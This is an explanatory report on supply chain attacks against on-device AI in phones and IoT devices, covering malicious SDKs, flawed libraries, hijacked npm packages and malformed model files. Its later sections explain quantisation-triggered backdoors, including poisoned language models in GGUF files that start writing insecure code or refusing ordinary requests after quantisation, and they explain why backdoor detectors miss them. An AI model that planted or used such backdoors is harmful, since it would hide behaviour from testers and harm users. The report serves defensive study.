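# Supply chain attacks on AI in phone apps and IoT devices, and what happens when the device is compromised

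## What is on-device AI made of, and who can attack it?

On-device AI is AI that runs on a phone, watch, camera or other gadget instead of on a company's remote servers. Its main part is a model, a file that holds the numbers a neural network learned in training (its weights) and the list of calculations that use them. These models recognise faces, filter spam, transcribe speech and, increasingly, write text. Google's software for running models, LiteRT, runs in more than 100,000 apps with billions of users, according to the company's *Built on the battle-tested foundation of TensorFlow Lite*. In *Harvesting Apple's Orchard*, Agyemang, Asante and colleagues (2026) counted 320 of Apple's own model files on one test installation of iOS 26.1.

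An on-device AI feature combines code, model files and chips from several companies. A supply chain attack reaches its victim through one of these suppliers, for example through a tampered code library or update. The model can also be attacked after it reaches the device, because its developer does not control the hardware. Anyone who gains full control of that hardware can usually copy or change the model.

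### Why firms put models on the device

Developers usually run AI on the device for speed, privacy and offline use. Google's LiteRT guide lists latency (no round trip to a server), privacy (no personal data leaves the device) and connectivity (no internet needed) among the constraints on on-device AI, along with file size and power consumption. According to Apple's *Integrating on-device AI models in your app with Core AI*, the developer also pays nothing per inference (one run of the model). In health care and finance, regulation typically limits sending sensitive data to outside servers, as *Protecting On-Device AI Inference* (Tsiatsikas, Fakis and colleagues, 2026) points out.

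Developers have less control over a model once it runs on people's phones. A bank that runs a model on its own servers can log every request and replace the model overnight, and customers see only the model's answers. *SoK* (Huang, Zheng and colleagues, 2026), a survey of attacks and defences for AI in mobile apps, describes shipping a model to phones as moving it outside the boundary that the developer controls. Strangers can then open the model file, which threatens its secrecy, or swap it, which threatens its integrity. The privacy gain also depends on the phone staying secure. Face images that never reach a server are safe from a breach there, but whoever controls the phone can take them directly from the device.

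### From training to an answer on the phone

Take a fictional bank whose app checks a customer's face before a large payment.

Engineers first train a neural network on servers, showing it many photographs until it can turn any picture of a face into a short list of numbers. The lists are similar for two pictures of the same person and different for pictures of different people. A bank would seldom train a network from scratch. It might adapt a pre-trained model from a public repository or buy the whole face check from a specialist firm, and either way people outside the bank did much of the training.

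Engineers train models in frameworks such as PyTorch, TensorFlow or JAX, which are too heavy for a phone, so a converter then writes the trained model out in a compact format for a particular runtime, the software library that loads a model file and carries out its calculations. ExecuTorch, PyTorch's runtime for phones and small devices, reads .pte files, and LiteRT reads .tflite files. According to PyTorch's ExecuTorch documentation, the first step in conversion is to capture the model as a graph of basic operations such as addition, multiplication and convolution. *ExecuTorch* (2026) describes a design that does as much work as possible during conversion so that the runtime on the device can stay small. Apple has announced a runtime named Core AI as the successor to Core ML, as InfoQ's *Apple Launches Core AI for Apple-Silicon Optimized On-Device Generative AI* (2026) reported. According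 to Apple's *Core AI*, neural networks now use the .aimodel format, while Core ML is still used for other kinds of model, such as decision trees.

Before shipping, engineers usually quantise the model, which means storing its weights as small integers to save memory and power. A weight typically takes 32 bits in training. As an 8-bit integer it takes a quarter of the space, so a model with ten million weights shrinks from about 40 megabytes to about 10. The rule that connects the two forms is

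w ≈ s(q − z)

where w is the original weight, q the stored integer, s the scale (the size of one step) and z the zero point (the integer that stands for zero). Suppose s = 0.02 and z = 0. Dividing a weight of 0.513 by 0.02 gives 25.65, which rounds to 26, and 26 is what the file holds. The runtime multiplies 26 by 0.02 and gets 0.52. The error is 0.007. With this scale it can never exceed 0.01, half a step, as long as the weight fits the range.

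In Google's *LiteRT 8-bit quantization specification*, stored weights run from −127 to 127, which at this scale covers −2.54 to 2.54. The zero point is always 0 for weights, but it can vary for activations, the values that flow through the network while it runs. The reason is arithmetic. To multiply an activation a by a weight b, the runtime has to work out

(q_a − z_a)(q_b − z_b) = q_a q_b − q_a z_b − q_b z_a + z_a z_b

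The last two terms depend only on constants in the finished model, so the runtime can compute them in advance. The term q_a z_b changes with every input, but it disappears if the weight zero point z_b is 0.

Quantisation does not hide the model. The scale needed to convert the integers back to approximate weights is stored with them, and Agyemang and colleagues found quantised weights as easy to interpret as full-precision ones. But quantisation slightly alters the model, so tests run beforehand are not on exactly the model that customers receive.

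The bank's developers then build the app, adding the model file, the runtime and usually several SDKs. These are ready-made packages of code from other companies, perhaps one from the face-check vendor and others for crash reports or analytics. On Google's app store, an "AI pack" may hold only models, up to 1.5 gigabytes compressed, and any code for running them has to ship in the app itself, according to Google's *Play for On-device AI (beta)*. The store can deliver the pack with the app, in the background straight after installation, or when the app first needs it, and it can send different versions to phones with different chips. Apple also lets an app download its model over the network, so an attacker could also take over the server that supplies it.

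Agyemang and colleagues traced three ways that models belonging to the phone itself reach Apple devices: inside the signed operating system, as separate assets that Apple can vary without a system update, and as downloads on demand. On a doorbell camera or similar gadget, the model may be part of the firmware, the system software that the maker installs.

When the customer confirms a payment, the runtime loads the model. Apple's Core AI first specialises it for the device and caches the result, so the phone now holds the model in more than one form. The app takes a camera frame, crops it to the face, resizes it and scales the pixel values to the range the model expects. The runtime then sends the calculations to the main processor (CPU), the graphics processor (GPU) or a neural processing unit (NPU), a part of the chip designed for this arithmetic. The speed of NPUs is a strong reason to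 bring in chip makers' code. *LiteRT* (Wang, Parikh and colleagues, 2026) reports up to 100 times the speed of a CPU, and its first production-ready integrations are for MediaTek and Qualcomm chips. The model outputs a list of numbers, which the app compares with the list on file for the customer. If the two are close enough, the payment goes ahead.

### Four layers and their suppliers

Huang and colleagues sort the parts of such a system into four layers. Applied to the bank's app, they look like this:

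| Layer | What it does | Who supplies it |
|---|---|---|
| Input handling | Reads the camera; crops, resizes and adjusts the picture | Google or Apple for the camera interface; the bank or the face-check vendor for the rest |
| Model file | Holds the weights and the graph of calculations | The bank, the vendor or the publisher of a pre-trained model, using a converter from Google, Apple or the PyTorch project |
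| Runtime | Loads the file, manages memory, sends work to the CPU, GPU or NPU | Google (LiteRT), Apple (Core ML, Core AI) or the PyTorch project (ExecuTorch), with NPU code from chip makers |
| Hardware isolation | Separates sensitive calculations from the rest of the device | Chip designers, phone makers and the maker of the operating system |

The bank may have written very little of this. The calculation can run in the ordinary environment, in a trusted execution environment (a part of the processor and memory isolated from the main operating system), or partly in each.

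A fault in one layer can disrupt the others. Huang and colleagues cite an experiment in which researchers inserted code into the steps that prepare images in real Android apps, such as resizing and rotation. The models' performance and speed changed, although the researchers had not touched the model files.

### What the sandbox protects, and what root removes

Phones keep apps apart with a sandbox. According to Android's *Application Sandbox* documentation, the system gives every app its own user ID and process, and the kernel, the core of the operating system, enforces the separation. On iOS, according to Apple's *Security of runtime process in iOS, iPadOS, and visionOS*, each app has its own home directory, no third-party app can open another's files, and the system partition is read-only. A rogue game on the customer's phone therefore cannot open the bank's stored face data. The game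 would generally need to compromise the kernel to get out of the sandbox on a properly configured Android phone.

However, the sandbox encloses the whole app, so an SDK inside the bank's app normally runs under the same user ID as the bank's own code and can read the same data.

The sandbox also doesn't restrain anyone with root, the account with the widest powers on a Unix-style system. On an ordinary Android phone, only the kernel and a few core services run as root. Android's *System and kernel security* documentation describes two ways to get it. On many phones, the owner can unlock the bootloader, the program that starts the operating system, and install a different system that grants root. Unlocking the bootloader erases the user's data. Someone who exploits a flaw in the kernel gets root without the erasure. (On iPhones, removing the restrictions is usually called jailbreaking.) The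 erasure protects a customer whose phone is stolen, but it hardly hinders an owner, who can reinstall the bank's app and receive the model with it.

Root access exposes apps' private files. Encrypting them with a key stored on the same phone does not help. According to Android, a key from a server helps only until the app receives it, because root users can then access it too. But SELinux, a set of access rules in the kernel, still restricts processes that run as root, and Verified Boot, a chain of signature checks at start-up, prevents root users from permanently changing the operating system.

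What an attacker can do on an Apple device depends on whether the attacker also controls start-up. Agyemang and colleagues distinguish root access on an otherwise intact device from a jailbreak that can lift the seal on the system volume. Root access is enough to read every system model, but not to rewrite those in the sealed volume. On a jailbroken virtual iPhone, they changed 16 bytes in the weights of a model that helps to arrange suggestions, which flipped its answer on seven of eight test inputs. They found no check on the weights when the model loaded. A reboot restored the original behaviour, though they expect that an attacker who controls start-up could make such a change last. They tested the model directly and did not observe a phone feature acting on the false answer.

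### Three attackers

**A hostile or hacked supplier** can reach the bank's customers through the bank's own app, without contacting them. For example, the face-check vendor, or an attacker who has broken into its systems, might release a tampered SDK under the vendor's name. The bank then builds the SDK into its app, signs the app as usual and sends it to every customer.

**An outsider can take over someone's device** through a malicious app, a flaw in how the phone handles messages, or a few minutes of physical access. The attacker wants the owner's money and data, and has to get past the sandbox and usually stay unnoticed afterwards.

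**A device's owner can attack the model on it.** The owner could be a competitor who wants the vendor's model for free, or a fraudster who wants to learn what will fool the face check.

A supplier attack can turn into a takeover of the whole device. The tampered SDK inside the bank's app can already reach the model and the camera pictures without an exploit. If it also carries an exploit for a kernel flaw, it can break out of the sandbox and give the attacker root on customers' phones. An outsider would have to compromise the phones one at a time to get the same access. Tampered firmware does not need the exploit, since parts of it already run with system privileges.

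The owner, by contrast, can attack the device without needing someone else to click on a link or lose a phone, and no victim is there to notice. After a failed attempt, the owner can reset the device and try again. What the owner learns often applies to other people's devices as well, because many of them receive the same model file. Agyemang and colleagues found that all 22 iPadOS models in one of Apple's formats were byte-for-byte identical to their iOS counterparts, and they conclude that a defect in one carries over wherever the same bytes run. To change the model on another customer's phone, however, the owner has to break into that phone or get into the supply chain.

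Huang and colleagues classify attackers by the point of attack: the input, the model file or the running process. They consider control of the input a strong and less practical assumption, because users normally control what their own phones record. That seems right for attacks on other people's phones, but it fails when the user is the attacker, as when a fraudster opens an account in someone else's name. The fraudster then controls what the camera records and also has access to the model file and the running process. Huang and colleagues do allow for this in attacks on the running process, which they call practical if the attackers use their own instrumented devices.

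Much of the research on defences focuses on protecting the model's owner. In the 71 papers that Tsiatsikas and colleagues reviewed, about half of the defences protect the developer's intellectual property, although only about a quarter of the attack papers concern its theft. Roughly a third of the attack papers deal with adversarial examples, which are inputs altered slightly so that a model misjudges them, but none of the defence papers address these. Studies can also leave out attacks through suppliers. Agyemang and colleagues, for example, exclude tampered converters from their study and assume that Apple's firmware and signed model files are authentic.

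## How does malicious code get into an AI app through its suppliers?

The fictional bank's app contains code from several companies, but a phone treats all of it as the bank's. Google's *SDK Runtime overview* explains that an SDK on Android shares the app's sandbox and normally inherits its permissions. If a customer lets the bank use the camera for the face check, the crash-reporting SDK can use the camera too, although the permission prompt showed only the bank's name.

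Developers often cannot read the code they are adding, because many SDKs arrive compiled, without the source. The bank can test whether such an SDK does its job, but ordinary tests seldom trigger a function that runs only when a remote server sends an instruction. An SDK also brings dependencies, which are other packages that its developers chose and that the build tools fetch automatically. The bank may therefore pick four SDKs and ship code from firms it has never heard of. The risk is greater in apps that a phone maker or carrier installs before sale. *Assessing Privacy Compliance of Android Third-Party SDKs* (2024) points out that these apps have high privileges and that users typically cannot remove them.

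Google tried to separate SDKs from apps by adding the SDK Runtime in Android 14. It ran SDKs in their own process, with separate memory and storage and a short list of permissions. Google designed it for advertising SDKs, and it would have suited few AI ones. The proposed default permissions did not include the camera, and Google proposed to exclude native code (code compiled directly for the processor), which AI runtimes generally need for speed. In October 2025, Google announced that it would retire the SDK Runtime and several other privacy technologies, citing low adoption (Chavez, 2025, *Update on Plans for Privacy Sandbox Technologies*).

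### SparkCat: a malicious SDK that reads photos

In late 2024 the security company Kaspersky discovered malware it named SparkCat in apps on both Google Play and Apple's App Store. Kaspersky's technical account, *Take my money* (Securelist, 2025), begins with ComeCome, a food delivery app for the United Arab Emirates and Indonesia.

When ComeCome started, it also started a component called Spark. The component's package name suggested analytics, which is ordinary in a delivery app. Spark fetched its settings from GitLab, a code-hosting site, then decrypted a second piece of code hidden among the app's files. This code used the text recogniser in ML Kit, Google's library of ready-made AI functions for apps. It chose a model for Latin, Korean, Chinese or Japanese characters, depending on the phone's language.

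Spark then waited until the user opened the customer support chat before requesting access to the photo gallery. The request seemed reasonable because people often send pictures to support staff. If the user refused, the attackers' server could make Spark repeat the request. Once the user agreed, the model ran on the phone and extracted text from the photos, and Spark compared the words with a list from the server.

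Kaspersky requested the lists and received terms in nine languages, which suggested that the attackers were looking for recovery phrases. A recovery phrase is a series of words that restores a cryptocurrency wallet, and anyone who has it can empty the wallet. Some people keep theirs as a screenshot. Spark uploaded pictures that matched the terms to the attackers. It could also select pictures by the number and length of the words in them, which Kaspersky thinks helped when the model misread a phrase.

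Spark could do this without root access or an operating system flaw because the user had given ComeCome access to their photos. The sandbox correctly kept ComeCome out of other apps' files.

The attackers used AI as a tool and had no interest in the app's own models. ML Kit worked as Google designed it to. Without text recognition on the phone, the attackers would have had to upload whole galleries and search them on their own servers, which would have used far more data and probably attracted more notice. An app without AI features can therefore carry an attack like this, and encrypting or hiding models would not have stopped this one.

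Kaspersky found 10 infected apps on Google Play and 11 on the App Store (*SparkCat trojan stealer infiltrates App Store and Google Play*). Users had downloaded the Google Play apps more than 242,000 times. That figure excludes App Store downloads, and it does not show how many people granted access to their photos or lost money. Apple removed the 11 apps from the App Store and said they shared code with 89 others it had already rejected or removed (Dataconomy, 2025). Apple's checks had evidently caught many related apps, though perhaps some only after release.

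Removing the apps did not end the campaign. In June 2025 ThaiCERT's *New Spyware “SparkKitty” Found on App Store and Play Store* (2025) described similar photo-stealing malware, again in both stores. In April 2026 Kaspersky (2026) reported a new SparkCat variant in two App Store apps and one Google Play app. The infected apps were business messengers and a food delivery app. The Android version looked for keywords in Japanese, Korean and Chinese, while the iOS version looked for recovery phrases in English and so threatened users in more regions. The developers had also added layers of disguise to the Android code, including code virtualisation, which translates a program into instructions for a made-up processor to make it harder to analyse.

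### Were the app developers victims or accomplices?

The malicious SDK SparkCat may not be a supply chain attack. In 2025, Kaspersky could not establish whether someone had inserted the code into the apps through a supplier or the developers had added it themselves.

The evidence doesn't settle whether the app developers knew about the malicious component. Some of the apps, such as the delivery services, seemed to belong to real businesses. Others were near-identical messengers with advertised AI features, all from one developer, and Kaspersky judged that they had been built as bait. Some of the infected iOS apps also contained a script that the developers had apparently used to build the component into the app. This shows that the component was added during an ordinary build, but a developer can run a supplier's script in good faith. The component also held a list of the apps it was meant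 for and could behave differently in each, so its makers knew which apps it would go into. They could have known this because they were conspiring with the developers, or because they were a supplier that knew its customers.

Kaspersky's 2026 report doesn't explain how either the new version of the malware or the earlier one got into the apps. It describes the apps carrying the new version as "infected legitimate apps", which might suggest that their developers were victims. But Kaspersky (2025) used nearly the same words for some of the apps carrying the earlier version, while saying that the route of infection was unclear. The company now believes that the same people wrote both versions.

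Which defences could work depends on whether the app's developers knew the SDK was malicious. More careful SDK checks by developers help only if the developers are honest. If they are accomplices, the app stores and the phone's permission system have to stop the attack.

### EngageLab: an honest SDK with a flaw

An SDK can also expose an app unintentionally. EngageLab's SDK handles push notifications and messages in Android apps. Microsoft (2026) found that a flaw in the SDK let other apps on the same phone get around Android's sandbox.

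Android apps communicate through intents, which are messages that ask a component of an app to do something. Android decides whether to deliver an intent partly by the sender's identity and permissions. EngageLab's SDK added a component that accepted intents from any app on the phone. A malicious app could send it an intent with a second request packed inside. The component unpacked the second request and sent it under the identity of the app that contained the SDK, such as a cryptocurrency wallet, so Android treated it as the wallet's own. The request could also give the malicious app read and write access to the wallet's private data, which lasted until the wallet revoked it.

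The wallet's developers could easily miss the problem because the component was not in the files they wrote. Android's build tools added it while assembling the app, when they generated the merged manifest, the final list of the app's components.

In the previous section, a rogue game on the customer's phone could not open the bank's stored face data. This SDK in the bank's app might have let the game open it, if the app also had a content provider (a component for sharing data) that could reach those files. With write access, the game could also have replaced a downloaded model. Microsoft did not test an attack on a model, but a model in an app's private storage has no special protection from this kind of flaw.

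The affected wallets had more than 30 million installations, and all the affected apps together had more than 50 million. Neither Microsoft nor EngageLab knows of anyone exploiting the flaw. An attack also required a malicious app on the same phone, as EngageLab stresses. SparkCat did more known harm, although the affected apps had about 200 times as many installations as SparkCat had Google Play downloads.

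The fix changed one setting so that other apps could no longer call the component. Microsoft found the flaw in April 2025, but the fix was not complete until November 3 because a first attempt in September did not satisfy the reviewers. EngageLab reminded developers to upgrade in February 2026. Every app contains its own copy of the SDK, so after the fix each developer had to rebuild the app and each user had to install the update. In the meantime, Google Play removed the vulnerable apps that Microsoft had detected, and Android added protection for people who already had one. Google's SDK Runtime would have let app stores deliver some SDK fixes directly, but its rules barred SDKs from sending notifications, so EngageLab's SDK could hardly have used it.

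### Attacks on developers' packages

Attackers can also attack the tools and packages that developers download to build an app. JavaScript programmers get many of theirs from npm, a public registry. In June 2026, attackers hijacked npm packages belonging to Mastra, an open-source framework for building AI applications. Microsoft (2026), which detected the attack, attributes it to Sapphire Sleet, a North Korean state group that mainly targets the financial sector.

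The attackers first published a harmless version of easy-day-js, an imitation of a popular package for handling dates. About 18 hours later they released a second version with a script that ran during installation. Within 20 minutes they used a Mastra maintainer's account to publish new versions of more than 140 Mastra packages, though Wiz, a cloud security company, counted 116. The only change to the main package was an added dependency on easy-day-js. The dependency specified the harmless version as a minimum, so npm fetched the newer, malicious one.

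The attackers uploaded their versions straight to npm, so a programmer who read Mastra's public source code would have found nothing wrong. According to Penligent's *Mastra npm Supply Chain Attack, What easy-day-js Did and How to Respond*, Mastra's incident report traces the theft of a publishing token to a LinkedIn message and a suspicious link that an employee clicked during a call. The company required a second login factor for its maintainers, but the stolen token worked without one.

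The installation script downloaded a second program, which collected browser history and a list of the victim's wallet extensions, then contacted the attackers' server for further commands. It ran on any computer that installed the packages, even if the developer never used them in an app. *Mastra npm Supply Chain Attack* (Likhith, 2026) put the packages' combined downloads at more than 1.1 million a week, though the malicious versions were the latest for only hours.

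The attack could not directly reach a finished phone app. The script ran on developers' Windows, macOS and Linux machines, and a phone does not install npm packages when it installs an app. The date library inside easy-day-js was byte-for-byte identical in the harmless and malicious versions, so an app that included it would have received working date functions and no malware. If the attackers had altered the library itself, malware could have reached phone apps written in JavaScript, because their build tools copy such libraries into the app.

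The indirect danger is greater. A computer that builds the bank's app may hold the source code, the model file and the keys that prove an update comes from the bank. An attacker who controls that computer could swap the model before the bank signs the app, and customers' phones would accept the altered app as genuine. An attacker who stole a key for the bank's app store account might not need the build computer.

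In November 2025, a wave of malicious npm packages exposed secrets belonging to developers at the cryptocurrency wallet company Trust Wallet, including a key for uploading its browser extension to Google's Chrome Web Store. The company is highly confident that this exposure allowed an attacker to publish a tampered version of the extension on December 24. That version bypassed the company's own review but passed Google's. The attacker drained 2,520 wallet addresses, and the company estimated that about $8.5 million in assets was affected. The attack did not affect Trust Wallet's phone app, but phone app developers also keep upload keys on their build systems.

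On March 31, 2026, a malicious version of Axios, another npm package, ran in the process that signs OpenAI's Mac apps. OpenAI's *Our response to the Axios developer tool compromise* (2026) concludes that the attackers probably did not get the signing certificate, but the company replaced it anyway. Its phone apps were not affected.

The second attack, in May, came closer to a phone app. Attackers who had tampered with the TanStack packages compromised two OpenAI employees' devices. They took a limited number of credentials from code repositories for the company's iOS, macOS and Windows products, according to Security Boulevard's *OpenAI Urges macOS Users to Update After TanStack Supply Chain Attack* (2026). OpenAI's *Our response to the TanStack npm supply chain attack* (2026) reports no evidence that anyone altered its software. The company was changing its certificates again, so Mac users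 had to update their apps, but iPhone users did not need to do anything (The Hacker News, 2026).

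## Can a model file carry an attack?

The fictional bank might download a pre-trained face model from a public repository such as Hugging Face. That file could harm customers in two ways. It may be malformed, triggering a bug in the runtime that lets an attacker run code inside the app. Or the file may be valid but contain a model that misbehaves, for example by accepting anyone who wears a certain pair of glasses. Fixing the runtime's bug can stop the first attack but not the second, because there the runtime is running the model correctly.

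### How a malformed file corrupts memory

Besides weights, a model file contains sizes, such as how many numbers each layer produces. The runtime uses these sizes to reserve memory. ExecuTorch's runtime is written in C++, which does not by itself stop a program from writing past the end of the memory it reserved. Such a write changes whatever is stored next to that memory. If that includes the address of code the program will run later, an attacker may be able to make the program run other code instead.

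Runtimes therefore check sizes before they write, but the check can go wrong too. Cygan, Vandevanter and Dahlgren (2026), in *PyTorch ExecuTorch Security Assessment*, describe a case they found while auditing ExecuTorch for the security company Trail of Bits. To work out how many bytes an array needed, the runtime multiplied the number of elements by the size of each one, here 4 bytes. The auditors made a file with an array of 2^62 elements:

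2^62 × 4 = 2^64

The largest number that fits in 64 bits is 2^64 − 1, so the result wrapped round to 0. The file reserved only 64 bytes for the array, but the runtime checked whether 0 bytes would fit, and the check passed. The model's next operation filled the array with a fixed value. It used the number of elements rather than the number of bytes, so it overwrote neighbouring memory until the program crashed. The auditors stopped at the crash, but they think an attacker who chose the operation and the value carefully might be able to run code.

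In the bank's app, that code would have the same powers and limits as a malicious SDK.

### Files that run code without a memory error

Some formats let a file run code by design. PyTorch developers have long saved models in Python's pickle format, and a pickle file can contain instructions that Python carries out as it loads the file. ExecuTorch's .pte files do not use pickle, but Cygan and colleagues found that its developer tools loaded another type of file, the ETRecord, in this unsafe way. Opening a stranger's ETRecord could have run the stranger's code on a developer's work computer, possibly the one that builds and signs the app. The tools now load such files in a mode that prevents this.

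Palo Alto Networks' *PAIT LITERT 301* advises developers to treat LiteRT files as packaged code because they can contain TensorFlow operations, including one that writes files. An attacker could use it to overwrite a file that another program later runs. *PAIT LITERT 302* distinguishes code that runs when a model is loaded from operations that run when the app uses the model. The file-writing operation is the second kind, so a security check that only loads the file would not trigger it. The danger is smaller on a phone than the warning suggests, because the app's runtime has to support the operation and the sandbox limits which files the app can write. A camera that runs its model with system privileges would have less protection.

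### Flaws found in 2025 and 2026

In August 2025, NVD's *CVE-2025-54949 Detail* (2025), an entry in the US government's vulnerability database, disclosed a flaw in how ExecuTorch loads models. A crafted file could write past the end of a memory area and potentially run code. OSV's *PYSEC-2026-333* (2026), an entry in a database of open-source vulnerabilities, rates the flaw 9.8 out of 10 and lists every version before 0.7.0 as affected. Three similar loading flaws have the same rating and fix: access outside a memory area (*PYSEC-2026-334*), overlapping memory areas (*PYSEC-2026-335*) and objects placed outside their area (*PYSEC-2026-332*). OSV also rates a group of related buffer overflows 9.8 (*PYSEC-2026-336*).

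These ratings probably overstate the danger to most phone apps, because they assume that an attacker can deliver the file over a network without any action by the victim. OSV's *PYSEC-2026-1351* (2026) rates another ExecuTorch overflow only 5.9, assuming that the attack is local and needs some participation by the user. Averlon's *CVE-2025-54952* rates the same flaw 9.8. How an app gets its models matters more than this difference. If the model comes inside the app's signed package, an outsider has no easy way to replace it. If users can pick models from a public repository, the higher rating is more accurate.

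The Trail of Bits audit found many more problems. Three consultants spent nine working weeks on ExecuTorch in January and February 2026 and reported 42 findings, eight of them high-severity. In 32 of the 42, the software did not properly check the data it received. One high-severity flaw came from an inequality sign that pointed the wrong way. A fairly simple fuzz test, in which a program automatically tries large numbers of malformed files, found many others. Cygan and colleagues are convinced that more high-severity flaws remain, and they advise developers not to use ExecuTorch for models from untrusted sources.

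By the end of April, the ExecuTorch team had fixed 37 of the findings and partly fixed three. It fully fixed seven of the eight high-severity flaws. For the eighth, it switched off the vulnerable feature in open-source builds but still used it internally. The two unfixed findings are low-severity and could make a program hang or run out of memory. The team also added a step that checks the whole file when the runtime loads it. OSTIF, the non-profit that commissioned the audit, recommends updating to the latest release. As with EngageLab's SDK, a fix reaches a phone only after the developer rebuilds the app with it.

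The auditors did not examine ExecuTorch's Android and iOS integration, or look in depth at the code that connects it to Apple, Qualcomm and MediaTek chips. They also rated one flaw as hard to exploit because small devices usually get their models from firmware or other trusted storage. That rating is reasonable for attacks by outsiders, but a supplier who provides the model for the firmware already has the access that an outsider would find hard to get.

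The same kind of mistake occurs in other software that handles models:

- **ArmNN**, Arm's software for running neural networks, can miscalculate a size when it reads a crafted LiteRT file. According to OffSeq's *CVE-2026-42627*, this affects versions up to March 27, 2026, and can crash the program but not expose or change data.
- **SentencePiece**, a Google library that splits text into pieces for language models, has model files of its own. *CVE-2026-1260* (2026) describes how a malicious one could corrupt memory and potentially run code. The flaw has a rating of 8.5, and version 0.2.1 fixes it.
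- **The EdgeTPU**, Google's AI chip, had an overflow in the part of its firmware that runs a model's graph, as INCIBE's *CVE-2026-0150* (2026) reports. An attacker needs root first, so a model file alone would not be enough.

LiteRT has had such flaws too. AVID, a database of AI vulnerabilities, lists one from 2022, when LiteRT was still called TensorFlow Lite. The flaw let a crafted model read and write outside the bounds of arrays. TensorFlow 2.8.0 fixed it.

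Neither these advisories nor the audit reports an attack on real users. OSV lists exploitation of the overflow it rates 5.9 as unreported. Someone has built a demonstration for the SentencePiece flaw. So far, the case for worrying about malformed model files rests on how easily testers have found flaws.

### Backdoors that appear after quantisation

A backdoor is hidden behaviour that appears only under a condition the attacker chose. In the bank's face check, the condition might be wearing the pair of glasses. The model would recognise everyone else correctly, so an ordinary accuracy test would miss the backdoor. An attacker can hide it further by making it work only after someone has quantised the model.

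In a toy example, two weights are 0.509 and 0.511, and the scale is 0.02, as before. Dividing the weights by the scale gives 25.45 and 25.55, which round to 25 and 26. The quantised model therefore uses 0.50 and 0.52, so rounding increases the difference between the weights from 0.002 to 0.02.

Now suppose that a unit in the network multiplies an input x by each weight and subtracts one result from the other:

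0.511x − 0.509x

Let x be 1 when the glasses are in the picture and 0 when they are not. The unit fires if the answer is above 0.01. With the glasses, the original model gets 0.002, so the unit does not fire, but the quantised model gets 0.02, so it does. Without the glasses, both models get 0.

The attacker can arrange this because rounding gives different weights the same value. Every weight between 0.51 and 0.53 becomes 0.52, so changing a weight within that range alters the original model but not the quantised one. A real network has millions of weights that an attacker can adjust this way.

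Ma, Qiu and colleagues (2021), in *Quantization Backdoors to Deep Learning Commercial Frameworks*, hid a backdoor that became active when TensorFlow Lite's standard conversion turned the model's weights into 8-bit integers. They first trained an image classifier to give the answer they wanted whenever a picture had a small white square in the corner. They then retrained it to ignore the square, but kept the scale fixed and let each weight move by at most half a rounding step. The weights still rounded to the same integers, so the quantised model kept the backdoor. An earlier attempt to train for both goals at once had been unstable because the goals conflicted.

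They tested three network designs on handwritten digits, small photographs and German traffic signs, nine models in all. Before conversion, the square produced the attacker's answer in 0.2% to 1.0% of cases, about what normal errors would cause. After conversion, it did so in 98.8% to 100% of cases. On pictures without the square, the quantised models' accuracy was within a quarter of a percentage point of that of clean models. The attack also worked on PyTorch Mobile, an earlier PyTorch runtime for phones, where conversion raised the success rate from 0.7% to 99.5%.

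Ma and colleagues tested the attack only on small pictures and simple tasks, not on a face check. But they used the real conversion tools, and the attack did not require tampering with them. Google's TensorFlow Lite team confirmed that it could not fix the problem by adjusting its software, because it comes from post-training quantisation in general.

### Poisoned language models in GGUF files

People who run language models on their own hardware often use llama.cpp or ollama, which read the GGUF format. A developer typically publishes the full-precision model, and a volunteer quantises it and uploads GGUF versions. *Mind the Gap* (Egashira, Staab et al., 2025) counts more than 70,000 shared models that use k-quants, the most popular family of GGUF quantisation. An attacker who publishes a poisoned original can rely on honest volunteers to activate the attack by quantising the model, and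 then to distribute it. If those volunteers sign their files, the signatures will be genuine, so checking them will not reveal the attack.

K-quants are harder to attack than the simple rounding in the toy case. They search for the scale that gives the least error in each small block of weights, so changing one weight can affect how others round. Attackers therefore cannot calculate exactly how far each weight can move without changing the quantised model. Egashira and colleagues instead froze the weights with the most influence on the scales and let each of the others move only between its original and quantised values. This kept enough of the quantised model intact for the attack to work.

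The attack was tested on Qwen2.5 models with 1.5 and 3 billion weights and on Llama 3.1 with 8 billion. Quantisation alone activates it, so the user does not have to supply a trigger. The table gives the results for Llama with a common 4-bit quantisation type.

| Behaviour | Clean original | Poisoned original | Poisoned model after quantisation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Code completions without a detected security flaw | 71.5% | 99.9% | 20.0% |
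| Ordinary requests refused | 0.7% | 1.4% | 24.2% |
| Answers that mention McDonald's, the planted word | 0.1% | 0.6% | 86.9% |

The poisoned original wrote safer code than the clean one, so it would have looked like the better choice in a security test. General knowledge scores hardly changed at this setting. In a separate test on four smaller models, between 0% and 15% of harmful requests succeeded before quantisation, and between 75% and 94% succeeded after it. At 4 bits per weight, a model with 3 billion weights takes about 1.5 gigabytes, which fits on a phone.

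One poisoned model worked across nine k-quant types, so the attacker does not have to guess which version a user will download. The share of secure code varied from 11% to 44% across those types. The method was less reliable with other kinds of quantisation. With GPTQ, secure code from the smallest Qwen model fell from 96.0% to 42.6%, but the planted word appeared in only about 1% of answers.

Later work has widened the range of attacks. *Hijacking a Trusted LLM in Real-World Quantized Deployments* (2026) cites attacks that work across GPTQ, GGUF and a third method, AWQ. It also presents an attack that needs only a LoRA adapter, a small add-on file that adjusts an existing model, so a user who starts from a trusted model can still install the attack. *Quantization-Triggered Backdoors in Language Models* (2026) notes that an outsider who publishes on a public hub can only aim at common settings,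 while someone inside a vendor may know which method the customer will use. This makes the bank's face-check vendor a more capable attacker than an anonymous uploader.

### Why tests miss these backdoors

Testing the full-precision original fails because the bad behaviour is not there yet. Ma and colleagues ran four well-known backdoor detectors on their originals, and none correctly identified the backdoor.

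Developers still have reasons to test the original model. Detectors usually expect full-precision weights, and some need information that a .tflite file does not readily provide. One original can yield many quantised versions, each needing its own test, and integer models may run slowly on a desktop computer. Ma and colleagues' computer took about six seconds per picture, or 83 hours for 50,000 pictures, until they wrote a program to imitate the integer arithmetic.

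Testing the converted file is better, because the backdoor is at least active in it. It helps most with attacks like those on Llama, where the quantised model misbehaves on ordinary requests. A tester who measured the security of the code it writes would see the drop from 99.9% to 20.0%, but checking only for harmful answers would miss it.

A backdoor with a trigger is harder to find. Of the four detectors tried on the converted image models, STRIP could separate pictures with the white square from clean ones, Neural Cleanse flagged four of the nine models, and the other two failed. Ma and colleagues then made a backdoor that worked only on pictures from certain classes. The trigger still succeeded 97.5% of the time, and all four detectors missed it. Defenders can't try every possible trigger, because even a colour patch of six by six pixels has 108 values with 256 levels each. *Quantization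 Blindspots* (2025) reports that how quantisation affects detectors depends on the dataset, so a detector that worked on one converted model may not work on another.

### Removing a backdoor without finding it

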